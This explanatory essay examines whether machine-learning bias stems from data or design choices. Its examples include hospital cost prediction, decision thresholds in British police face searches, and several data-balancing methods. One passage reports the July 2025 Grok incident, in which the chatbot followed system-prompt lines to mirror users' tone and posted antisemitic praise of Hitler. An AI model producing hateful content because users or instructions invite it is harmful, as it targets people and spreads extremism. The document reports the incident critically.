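Even PULSE is a less clear example than LeCun suggested. The program starts from an image of 16 by 16 pixels and searches for a realistic face of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that would look the same when shrunk. Each original pixel has to become 4,096 new ones, so many faces fit, and the program's search procedure determines which one the user sees. In *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't) tell us about AI bias*, James Vincent (2020) reported that the artist Mario Klingemann used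 the same generator and the same pixelated picture to produce faces that weren't white. LeCun's prediction about Senegal is probably right too, so changing either the data or the search would have changed the result.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, made a general argument against blaming bias on data alone in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). Two models can learn from the same data and reach nearly the same overall accuracy, yet make very different numbers of mistakes about small groups. An engineer who chooses between them therefore affects those groups, even if nobody checks. Even a different random seed can shift a model's measured bias slightly. Hooker also argued that repairing a dataset usually requires knowing who belongs to which group, which is often missing or expensive to collect, while a design choice may be easy to change.

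In many of Hooker's examples, the harm falls hardest on groups that were scarce in the data. With balanced data, the same design choices might have hurt everyone about equally, and Hooker doesn't deny that data and design interact. But nobody can balance a dataset for everything. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, six age bands and ten countries already make 600 combinations, before counting differences in lighting or clothing. Some combinations will always be rare, so how a model treats rare cases matters even when the data are curated very carefully.

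### The target: predicting cost instead of illness

American hospitals offer patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, and many hospitals use software to decide who needs them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial program at one large teaching hospital, using the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients.

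The program didn't use race as an input. It used insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year, and the hospital automatically put forward those who scored in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both races, but Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor or take time off work, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. Suppose that each illness adds $2,000 to a white patient's yearly costs, and that a Black patient with the same illnesses costs $1,800 less. With a cutoff of $8,000, even a model that predicted cost perfectly would admit white patients with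 four illnesses, while Black patients would need 4.9.

To estimate how many people were affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The company that sold the program then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the new target reduced that gap by 84%.

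With more patients in the training set, the program would have predicted bills more precisely but kept the same bias. Using diagnoses as the label did help, and the hospital already had them in the same records as the bills. Curation that includes choosing labels could therefore have prevented much of the harm. It probably would not have prevented all of it, because people who rarely see a doctor also receive fewer diagnoses, so a count of recorded illnesses is still only a proxy for how sick someone is.

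### Compression, privacy and the length of training

Pruning shrinks a model for cheaper hardware by setting the parameters closest to zero to exactly zero. These parameters contribute least on average, but some of them may matter a lot for an unusual face. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) tested this with networks that judged whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Blond men were under 1% of the training photographs. Heavy pruning had little effect on overall accuracy but raised the errors on some scarce groups much more than on others.

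A model's error on a small group can rise sharply while its average error barely changes. Suppose 99% of the test photographs belong to a common group and 1% to a rare one, and compression raises the error from 5% to 5.1% on the common group and from 20% to 40% on the rare one. The overall error rises from 5.15% to 5.45%. Most engineers would accept that increase in return for a model a tenth of the size.

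Privacy methods can have a similar effect for a different reason. To stop a model from memorising individual people, engineers can limit how much any one example changes it. Each example pushes the parameters in some direction by some amount, and that push is a list of numbers g called the gradient. The training program replaces it with

g · min(1, C / |g|)

where |g| is the size of the push and C is a fixed limit. It then adds random noise to the total. With C set to 1, a push of size 0.5 goes through unchanged, while a push of size 4 loses three quarters of its strength. The examples that push hardest tend to be those the model still gets wrong, and these are often from scarce groups. The noise also does more to drown out a pattern that only a few examples support. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that a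 program for classifying faces by sex was less accurate on dark-skinned faces than on light-skinned ones, and that training it this way widened the gap.

The effect of training time is harder to predict. A group that supplies 2% of the examples has little influence on each adjustment to the model, so the model may learn common patterns first and rare ones late. Stopping early would then leave the smaller group worse off. But a model that trains for very long can also start to fit chance details in its few examples of a group, which makes it perform worse on new examples from that group.

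More examples of the underrepresented groups would probably have reduced the damage from pruning and privacy protection. A larger model or a looser limit on each example's influence would have reduced it too, but the first requires more hardware and the second weakens privacy.

### How a 70/30 split can become 100/0

A model amplifies bias when its output is more skewed than its training data. The simplest kind of amplification comes from how engineers turn the model's probabilities into an answer. Suppose 70% of the nurses in an image generator's training pictures are women, and the model has learned this proportion exactly. If a user asks for a nurse without specifying the nurse's sex, the model gives "woman" a probability of 70%.

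If the program draws each answer at random according to these probabilities, a thousand requests will produce about 700 women and 300 men. If it always picks the likeliest answer, they will produce a thousand women. Nothing about the data or the model's parameters has changed. Many language models have a setting called temperature, T, that gives results in between. With two possible answers, the chance of the first becomes

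p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

When T is 1, this equals p. When T is 0.5, a probability of 70% becomes 84%, and as T approaches zero, it approaches 100%.

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports this general kind of amplification in a program that labels what people are doing in photographs. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training pictures but only 16% of those the program labelled as cooking. The program reported only the most likely combination of labels for each picture, so when a person's sex was hard to see, the usual pattern in the data could determine which sex was reported.

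Balancing the data is an unreliable fix for this amplification. Always picking the likeliest answer turns a 51/49 split into 100/0, just as it does a 70/30 split, so the split would have to be exactly even for every occupation and every way of phrasing a request. Sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities removes the amplification but keeps the original 70/30 split. Anyone who thinks that split is unfair has to change the data, the model or the request.

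#### Amplification as a wider gap in errors

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use the term for something else. They ask whether one model trained on two groups together has a wider gap in errors than two models trained on the groups separately. Let R₁ and R₂ be the expected errors on the two groups, f₁ and f₂ the separate models, and f the shared one. Then

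expected disparity = |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|

observed disparity = |R₂(f) − R₁(f)|

amplification = observed disparity / expected disparity

If separate models for two groups have errors of 4 and 6, and a shared model has errors of 4 and 9, the gap between the groups grows from 2 to 5 and the amplification is 5 / 2 = 2.5. Any value above 1 counts as amplification. The gap between the separate models is the expected disparity, which accounts for one group being harder to predict. Dividing by it isolates the effect of sharing a model.

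A very small example shows how this can happen when both groups supply half of the data. A model predicts a number by multiplying one input x by a weight w. The right weight is 1 for group A and 4 for group B. The inputs vary more in group A, where the average of x² is 2, than in group B, where it is 1. With plenty of data and no noise, the shared model picks the w that minimises

½ · 2(w − 1)² + ½ · 1(w − 4)²

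The shared model's weight is w = 2, which is closer to A's weight of 1 than to B's weight of 4. The expected squared error is 2 × (2 − 1)² = 2 for group A and 1 × (2 − 4)² = 4 for group B. Separate models would have made no errors. The shared model fits A better because A's inputs are larger, so the same error in the weight produces a larger squared error for A.

Subramonian and colleagues worked out the general case for ridge regression, a method that fits a weight to each input while penalising large weights. They also studied a version that first compresses the inputs into a chosen number of features, with that number serving as a rough stand-in for the size of a neural network. Their formulas give each group's error in the limit of very large datasets, as a function of the ratios of inputs and parameters to training examples, the noise in each group's labels and each group's share of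 the data.

Amplification occurred even with balanced groups and no misleading correlations. In some settings, the best penalty strength or stopping time for training avoided it. Some gaps between the groups remained however many parameters the model had. The predictions matched experiments on artificial data and on a set of coloured handwritten digits.

This is a theory of very simple models. The researchers note that amplification may work differently in nonlinear networks, which include practically every network in use. However, the earlier work they survey suggests that the same factors matter in larger systems. They cite an image-classification study by Hall and colleagues (2022) in which amplification varied greatly with model size, training set size and length of training.

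Better data would be of limited help in the small example. Raising B's share of the data to about 59% would make the errors for A and B equal, at 3.1 each, by making the model worse for A. Giving the model an input that identifies the group, and a separate weight for each group, would remove both errors, though the law may forbid this in some uses.

### The decision threshold: face searches by British police

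British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. They run around 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database. The software, made by the German company Cognitec, gives each comparison a similarity score and lists the photographs that score above a threshold. A trained user and then an investigator are supposed to check the results, which count as intelligence, not evidence.

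The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested this software for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The laboratory took photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from acting agencies, and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white men and women. When the volunteer's own photograph was in the database, the software, with no threshold, ranked the right person first in all but three of 3,513 searches.

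In another 3,914 searches the volunteer wasn't in the database, so any match was wrong. The false positive rates below are the percentages of these searches that returned at least one person.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
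| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The same software, with the same training, can therefore be either free of false matches or very biased, depending on the threshold the user sets. The size of the bias also depends on how we measure it. When the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people goes from 4.4 times the rate for white people to well over 100 times, so by that measure the bias gets much worse. But the difference between the two rates shrinks from 39 percentage points to 5.5, and far fewer people of any group end up on a list by mistake.

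The ratio of 100 or more is also very imprecise. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, and the rate and its error would be equal if a single white volunteer had produced all the white false matches. In that case, a second such volunteer could have halved the ratio, and without the first it would have been infinite. The direction of the difference is much less doubtful, because the 9.9% rate for Black women has a standard error of only 2.6 percentage points.

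Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false matches but creates a gap in how often the software finds true ones. It finds 98% of them for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people, with the lowest rate, 83%, for Black men. A missed match may help a guilty suspect, but it is bad for the victim and for the families of missing or dead people whom police also try to identify this way.

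#### Who ends up on the list

A false match to a security camera picture can make someone in the database a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with, while the person in the picture loses nothing. Most false matches come from the same group as the person searched for, so a group's risk depends on how often its members are searched for as well as on the software.

To illustrate this, the laboratory weighted its searches to match police arrest figures, in which about 69% of people are white men and 1% are Black women. Without a threshold, white men made up 47% of the wrong people at the top of the list and Black women 4%. With a threshold of 0.70, those shares were 29% and 9%. Some of the difference from the arrest figures comes from the test database, which contains as many Black women as white men, while the real one almost certainly doesn't. The laboratory concluded that the mix of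 people police search for can matter more than the bias in the software.

#### Police raised the threshold, then lowered it

In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces, ordered a higher threshold. According to its documents, this significantly reduced the bias, but the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

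At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would cut the number with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. The figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. Police may have lost many good leads as well as false ones, because blurred pictures from a security camera may get lower scores even when the match is right. In the laboratory's test, going from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the true matches, but the volunteers' photographs were generally sharp and well posed. DESIblitz quotes the police lead for the database, who said the decision to go back was "not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

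The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that at the police setting the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches. In the table, the software reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, so police were probably using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the test found large differences between groups.

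The policing minister told Parliament in a written answer that ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, seven months after the Home Office received the first findings (Jones, 2026, *Police: Biometrics*). The public did not learn of it until December 2025.

#### What happened in 2026

In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the home secretary (*Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026) to ask whether police were still using the old software, and whether anything would restrict them to unbiased settings on its replacement. The committee also mentioned allegations that false matches had led to the arrest of innocent men from ethnic minorities. In another written answer that month, Jones said the Home Office gives no guidance on thresholds. A chief constable sets a threshold for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches.

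In November, the police inspectorate reported that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The inspectorate also said that some investigators didn't know the results weren't evidence, and that some acted on possible matches without enough further checks. Its report is summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The investigators' lapses weaken the official defence of the lower threshold, which relied on people catching the software's mistakes. A week before the report, the Home Office had announced new legislation and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

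The replacement software, from the French company Idemia, scores similarity on a different scale. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it on the same photographs in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981, the software found every true match and made no false ones, for any group. At a much lower threshold, where 5% of searches gave a false match, the only significant differences were between age groups. At a much higher threshold, it missed more Black people than Asian or white people, and more women than men. The committee was therefore right to ask about settings, although the new software has a far wider safe range on clear photographs.

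Better training data might have prevented the harm. Black women may get high similarity scores because the Cognitec software learned from too few of their faces, but the tests can't show this, since they compare finished programs. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that police had version 5.5 when 5.9 was available. Cognitec says its later versions significantly reduced the bias, which may be partly due to a better design. Even with the software they had, police could have removed most of the false matches by keeping the higher threshold, but they chose not to because it produced fewer leads.

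### Instructions to a finished model

Companies usually give a chatbot a system prompt, a set of written instructions that it receives before every conversation. Changing the instructions takes minutes and doesn't alter the model's parameters. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler in replies to users.

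xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that feeds the model its instructions, which had been active for 16 hours. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. It had experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. When users posted extremist views, Grok followed them. xAI removed the instructions.

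This explanation comes from the company itself, for which a faulty instruction is less embarrassing than a faulty model. It is still plausible, because an instruction to match the tone of a post will produce hateful replies to hateful posts. Training data also played a part, since a model trained on no antisemitic text would have difficulty producing it. But removing all such text from pretraining would be very difficult, and Grok could still have copied the users' posts. Post-training on examples of refusing to join in might have made Grok more resistant, but testing the new instructions on a few hundred hostile posts before release would have been much quicker.

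## Can changing the data remove the bias?

Changing the training data can reduce a model's bias, sometimes by a lot, but seldom removes it. One reason is that engineers can balance only what they have labelled, while a model learns from everything in a picture or text. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, takes an optimistic view of resampling, reweighting and synthetic data as ways to make models fairer. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models change during training, calls this approach trial and error, because no theory yet predicts which change to the data will produce a desired behaviour.

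| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting more from scarce groups | The number of examples of a group | New examples can repeat old associations and bad labels |
| Balancing | Groups' shares, or what they appear with | It misses whatever nobody has labelled |
| Removing chosen items | Items that seem to cause a group's errors | Someone has to estimate each item's effect |
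| Filtering less | Material that filters had rejected comes back | The web's own skew remains, and harmful material returns |
| Adding synthetic data | A model writes or rewrites examples | The new examples can carry that model's biases |

When data is scarce, as with the reviews of books by women, the obvious remedy is to collect more, though some gaps remain however much data developers add. The other remedies use data that developers already have or can generate.

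### Balanced labels didn't stop amplification

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested balancing on two collections of photographs: COCO, which has labels for objects, and imSitu, which has labels for actions. They trained networks to predict these labels but not the sex of the person shown. Then they trained another program, the attacker, to guess the person's sex from the labels alone. They gave it equal numbers of examples for men and women, so random guessing would succeed half the time. The attacker's success rate is called leakage.

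A network makes mistakes, which blur any pattern in its output. For a fair comparison, the team corrupted the human labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the network's, and defined

amplification = leakage from the network − leakage from equally inaccurate labels

To balance the data, they discarded pictures until every label appeared about as often with men as with women.

| Training data | Leakage from human labels | Leakage from network | Leakage from equally inaccurate labels | Amplification (points) |
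|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.72% | 70.46% | 60.53% | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15% | 63.22% | 52.85% | 10.37 |
| imSitu, original | 68.26% | 76.93% | 56.46% | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99% | 74.83% | 53.20% | 21.63 |

After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about a person's sex, but amplification was as high as before. The COCO network's output did reveal less than it had. But balancing left only 6,156 of the 22,826 COCO training pictures, and average precision, a measure of accuracy, fell from 58% to 48%. The amplification figures may be somewhat too high, because the attacker had access to the network's raw scores, which carry more information than the yes-or-no labels used for comparison.

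Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks used cues nobody had labelled, such as children. Suppose a balanced collection has 100 pictures in each of four groups, and children appear in 60 of the pictures of women cooking, 40 of men cooking, 30 of women doing something else and 10 of men doing something else. Cooking is then shown in 71% of the pictures with a child and 38% of those without. A model that relied only on this cue would label 90 women and 50 men as cooking, although 100 of each are.

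Labelling the children too would deal with that cue but leave countless others. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers to guess a person's sex from altered pictures. When a rectangle hid the person, the classifier still reached an AUC of 70.8% on COCO (chance is 50%). A classifier given only the average amounts of red, green and blue in a picture reached 58.0%, probably because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields and many pictures of women are close-ups. These results show that the cues exist, but not that every model uses them unfairly. Still, nobody could remove all the cues without also removing what a model needs to recognise objects.

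Wang and colleagues' own remedy changes the model. A second network, the critic, tries to guess the person's sex from the first network's internal numbers, while the first network minimises

task loss − λ · critic's loss

The first network is therefore rewarded when the critic fails, and λ sets the size of that reward. On the original COCO pictures, this method cut amplification from 9.9 points to 4.6, and on imSitu from 20.5 to 6.6, while reducing accuracy much less than balancing did. However, Meister and colleagues found that 76.8% of the information it removed came from the scene rather than the person.

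### An algorithm that balances groups and what they appear with

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tried balancing on a far larger scale. OpenAI's reweighting for DALL·E 2 restored the proportions that a filter had disturbed, whereas this algorithm aims for proportions that its user chooses. It works as follows:

1. A classifier examines each picture, and a text search examines its caption, for signs of a person's sex and occupation. The algorithm keeps the two sets of labels separate, because a caption may mention a doctor whom the classifier didn't recognise.
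2. The user sets a target share π for each group and decides how far the result may miss it.
3. The algorithm looks for a weight q between 0 and 1 for every picture-caption pair, so that for each group and occupation

|average of q · (s − π)| ≤ ε₁

|average of q · (s − π) · y| ≤ ε₂

4. Among the possible weights, it prefers those closest to a chosen average, so that it alters the data as little as possible. If the conditions conflict, it accepts some violations at a cost.
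5. It processes the pairs one at a time and keeps a running penalty for each condition. A pair that would worsen a current excess gets a lower weight, and the penalties then adjust.
6. The final program keeps each pair with probability q.

Here s is 1 if the pair shows the group and 0 if it doesn't, y is defined the same way for the occupation, and the two ε's are the tolerances. The first condition controls how often a group appears, and the second controls how often it appears with each occupation.

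Suppose a collection has 600 pictures of men, including 120 pilots, and 400 of women, including 20 pilots, and the target is half women. One solution is to keep every picture of a woman, a sixth of the male pilots and 79% of the other men. This leaves about 400 pictures of each sex, with 20 pilots in each group. Discarding 200 men at random would also equalise the sexes, but would leave about 80 male pilots and 20 female ones.

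#### Where it helped

The team trained more than 150 CLIP models, which match pictures with captions, on a billion pairs each. Balancing removed about 10% of the data. To test whether the models favoured one sex for no reason, the researchers had them match each of 8,000 ImageNet pictures, most of which don't show people, with "man" or "woman". Balancing reduced this bias. The data used last in training mattered most, even if they made up only 10% of the total, so a short final round of training on balanced data was an effective way to reduce the bias.

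Balancing the data also weakened the models' links between sex and occupation, but switching to balanced data late in training worked less well here. The improvement depended on how long a model had trained on balanced data, regardless of whether that training came first or last.

The researchers knew that unlabelled cues could also create bias. A model might link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere. They asked a language model for objects that might connect sex with occupation, such as briefcases and microscopes, and balanced 42 of them as well. This helped with the preference for "man" or "woman" but gave worse results for occupations than the simpler balancing did, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once. They also warn that balancing an incomplete list of cues can strengthen a link instead of weakening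 it.

#### The effect on quality

The balanced models were better at classifying pictures but worse at retrieval, which means matching pictures with captions. Balancing had removed many pictures of people, and detections of "adult" fell by about a quarter. ImageNet, a classification test, contains few people, while about 40% of the pictures in the COCO retrieval test have captions that mention people. When the researchers instead dropped pictures of people at random, they got the same pattern, which is good evidence that the loss of these pictures caused it.

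They then trained a newer kind of model, SigLIP, on ten billion examples from which another filter had removed poorly matched captions. Here balancing slightly improved both abilities, raising success at finding COCO captions from 86.0% to 87.1% and ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5%. The comparison doesn't show whether the filter, the new design or the longer training prevented the earlier loss.

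To measure bias in SigLIP, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed it a man and a woman and asked which had a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation, balancing the data reduced the gap between the sexes from 38.8 percentage points to 29.9 on one collection of faces, or from a split of about 69–31 to 65–35. On two other collections, the gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 and from 28.4 to 20.5. These are real improvements, but a 65–35 split is still a large bias. They conclude that balancing is worth doing from the start of training but isn't enough by itself.

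### Removing the items that cause a group's errors

Balancing treats all items of an overrepresented kind alike, though some may do far more harm than others. Data attribution estimates how much each training item contributes to a model's answers. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) used these estimates to choose which items to delete.

For each test item z, they approximate the model's confidence in the right answer as a sum over the training set D:

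confidence on z ≈ Σ τ(z)ᵢ, for every item i in D

If τ(z)ᵢ is negative, training item i makes the model less confident in the right answer. The method estimates these numbers without retraining the model for every deletion. It calculates how each training item and each test item would change the model's parameters, and compares the changes. It then averages the results over many models, typically 100, each trained on half the data.

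The next step is to average τ over the test items of each group g, which gives τ(g)ᵢ, and combine the groups into one score:

Aᵢ = Σ_g e^(ℓ_g) · τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g e^(ℓ_g)

where ℓ_g is the model's average loss on group g, so groups with worse results count more. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. Their weights are then 27% and 73%. A training item that adds 0.02 for the first group and subtracts 0.01 for the second scores 0.27 × 0.02 − 0.73 × 0.01 = −0.0019. The method removes every item with a negative score and trains a new model.

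The researchers tested this on four tasks, each with a misleading pattern in the training data. In the age task, for example, most of the young celebrities were women and most of the old ones were men. The figures are the accuracy on the group where the model did worst.

| Task | Ordinary training | Balancing by removal | Balancing by resampling | Attribution | Attribution without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
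| Is this celebrity old or young? | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Is this celebrity blond? | 45.9% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Is this a land bird or a water bird? | 57.9% | 85.5% | 81.2% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 67.2% | 67.8% | 68.4% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

If we count both versions, attribution was the best or tied for best of these remedies on every task, though resampling did about as well for age. It also needs fewer group labels than balancing, which requires one for every training item. Standard attribution needs labels only for a small validation set, and the other version finds groups automatically by looking for test items that depend on unusual parts of the training data.

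In the age task, balancing by removal discarded 30,000 of 50,000 pictures, while attribution needed to discard only about 10,000. The kinds of picture with the worst scores had many labelling errors, such as confusion between platinum blond and grey hair, so part of the problem was bad labels, which balancing the sexes wouldn't have corrected.

These are small classification tasks, and the age data were deliberately skewed. Researchers have since extended attribution to larger generative models. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, includes finding toxic or biased training items and describes early work on this task as promising. *GUDA* (2026) estimates how much whole groups of training pictures contribute to an image generator's output, but its experiments cover artistic styles and objects, not groups of people. By November 2026, *Data Attribution Should Steer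 Pretraining* was arguing that attribution is distinctively useful for explanation, since the items that influenced a model most aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. The evidence for using attribution to repair a classifier is stronger than the evidence for using it to choose a language model's training data.

### Rewriting a language model's corpus

The 25 data recipes differed in which existing text they used, but Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) changed the text itself in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. They used small language models trained on about 100 million words. Each run took about 30 hours of computing on one graphics processor, compared with over 500 for BERT, a well-known older model, so they could change the corpus and train again from scratch.

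Words for men made up 2.07% of the corpus and words for women 1.03%. For each sentence with a gendered word, the team added a copy with the gender swapped, such as "she is a surgeon" for "he is a surgeon". This made the corpus about 59% larger. In a control run, they duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences without swapping gender. Swapping clearly reduced the average stereotype score, while plain duplication reduced it only a little. Both slowed the model's learning by a similar amount. The results were similar across four random seeds.

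Toxic or hateful sentences made up 3.39% of the corpus. Deleting them significantly reduced the stereotype score and slightly harmed the model's language ability. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed language ability by a similar amount but did not reduce bias as much. The team also had a much larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, which kept nearly all of the text but reduced bias surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting may have added the larger model's style and biases.

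The controls make this some of the best evidence that changing a corpus changes a language model's stereotypes. But the models are tiny and fill in missing words instead of writing replies, and stereotype scores can't show how an assistant would treat its users. Trhlik and colleagues present their models as a way to find promising methods with little compute. They say other researchers should then test those methods on larger models.

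Applying similar methods to a web corpus would require knowing who each passage mentions and how it portrays them. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a system that labels both in text from Common Crawl.

### Filtering less

If a filter made a group scarce in the training data, the simplest repair is to remove the filter. In a May 2026 experiment by Mohri and colleagues, large enough models did better on unfiltered text, which suggests that removing a filter needn't make a model less capable. Models with 330 million parameters eventually did better when the team added web pages with their words in random order, except in the test with the most of these pages, where the model was still improving when the run ended.

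But the experiment measured language modelling, not bias, so it doesn't show that an unfiltered model would be fairer. Removing a blocklist would restore harmless pages in African American English along with pornography and slurs, and the web would still contain more text about some groups than others.

The evidence on toxic text is also mixed. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, deleting it reduced stereotypes. But Mohri and colleagues cite other work arguing that toxic behaviour is easier to remove in post-training if the model saw toxic text in pretraining. Both could be true, so whether to delete toxic text may depend on whether the developer cares about the model straight after pretraining or the finished assistant.

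### Synthetic data can carry bias

Swapping "he" and "she" by a fixed rule changes the text in a known way, but a language model that writes whole passages can add its own associations. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, each beginning with the opening words of a real one, and was trained on those. They repeated this for five rounds.

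The bias score compares how often the model recognised the right profession for men and for women, squaring the difference for each profession and averaging the results. It rose from 13.2 after training on human text to 15.8 after one round of training on synthetic text and 19.4 after five. The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge barely changed in the first round, from 42.1% to 42.0%, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the early rise in bias. The model tended to become worse at recognising male nurses and female professors.

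The researchers conclude that bias grows before ordinary measures show damage. Their first round supports this, but the later rounds are less clear. By the fifth, the knowledge score had fallen to 32.1%. When the model wrote from three sample biographies instead of a real opening, the bias score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and had fallen back to 13.5 by the fifth. The team also cites improving perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but they calculated it on each round's own training data, so it may have improved only because machine-written biographies are easier to predict. Still, in all four versions of the experiment, the bias score was higher after one synthetic round than after training on human text.

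Checking synthetic text for statements about a group may not be enough to catch bias. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that bias can pass through text that never mentions the group.

### Balanced relative to which population?

Every kind of balancing needs a target, and no algorithm can supply one. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues don't fix the target share, π, because the right value depends on the context. To demonstrate their program, they set π to the median share across the categories, which was 12% of images for each sex and 1% for each age group. Equal shares are easy to specify, but they may not match the makeup of the people who will use the system.

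As with the image search for "CEO", knowing the accurate figures isn't enough to choose the right proportions for the data. Suppose 90% of a city's nurses are women. A recruitment campaign might want pictures in which half of the nurses are women. Removing every correlation between sex and occupation from a collection with equal numbers of men and women would also produce that proportion. But a program that estimates how many uniforms to order in women's sizes needs the real figure of 90%.

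The target also depends on place. People of Asian descent are a majority in India but a minority in Britain, so a company that sells one image generator in both countries can't match both populations with a single set of shares. A group's share of the population isn't always its best share of the training data, either. Rolf and colleagues' formula gave a group with 20% of the population 28% of the training set, but someone still had to supply the 20% figure as an input.

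Someone first has to decide which groups to count. The labels in most of these experiments allow only for men and women, as judged by software or strangers. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address which characteristics matter or which associations are acceptable. A developer has to decide both, as well as whom the system is meant to serve, before the algorithm can calculate any weights.

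## What does a datasheet record, and how does that bear on bias?

A datasheet records why people made a dataset, what is in it, how they collected and processed it, and what others should use it for. An engineer can learn from it that a group is scarce, that the labels are guesses or that a filter removed far more of one group than another, but only if the dataset's makers measured these things and wrote them down. The standard list of questions doesn't include one about how much of each group a filter removed.

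### From capacitors to datasets

The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers publish a datasheet for each component. It lists the component's tolerances and the stress tests it has been through, so that an engineer can decide whether it suits a particular job. Timnit Gebru, who designed circuits at Apple before moving into AI research, told the engineering magazine IEEE Pulse that the proposal was to do something similar for datasets.

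*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the datasheet of a small capacitor, a part that stores electric charge. The datasheet gives the capacitor's working temperatures, how far its capacitance may differ from the stated value, and a graph of how it changes over 1,000 hours. Component datasheets range from two pages to more than fifty. Gebru and colleagues suggested three to five pages for a dataset.

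"Datasheets for Datasets" also draws on industries where unrepresentative tests had hurt people. American safety standards have required crash-test dummies since 1973, but almost all the early ones were modelled on men's bodies, and frontal crash tests didn't have to include a "female" dummy until 2011. A study of cars made between 1998 and 2008 found that women wearing seat belts were 47% more likely than men to suffer serious injuries in similar accidents.

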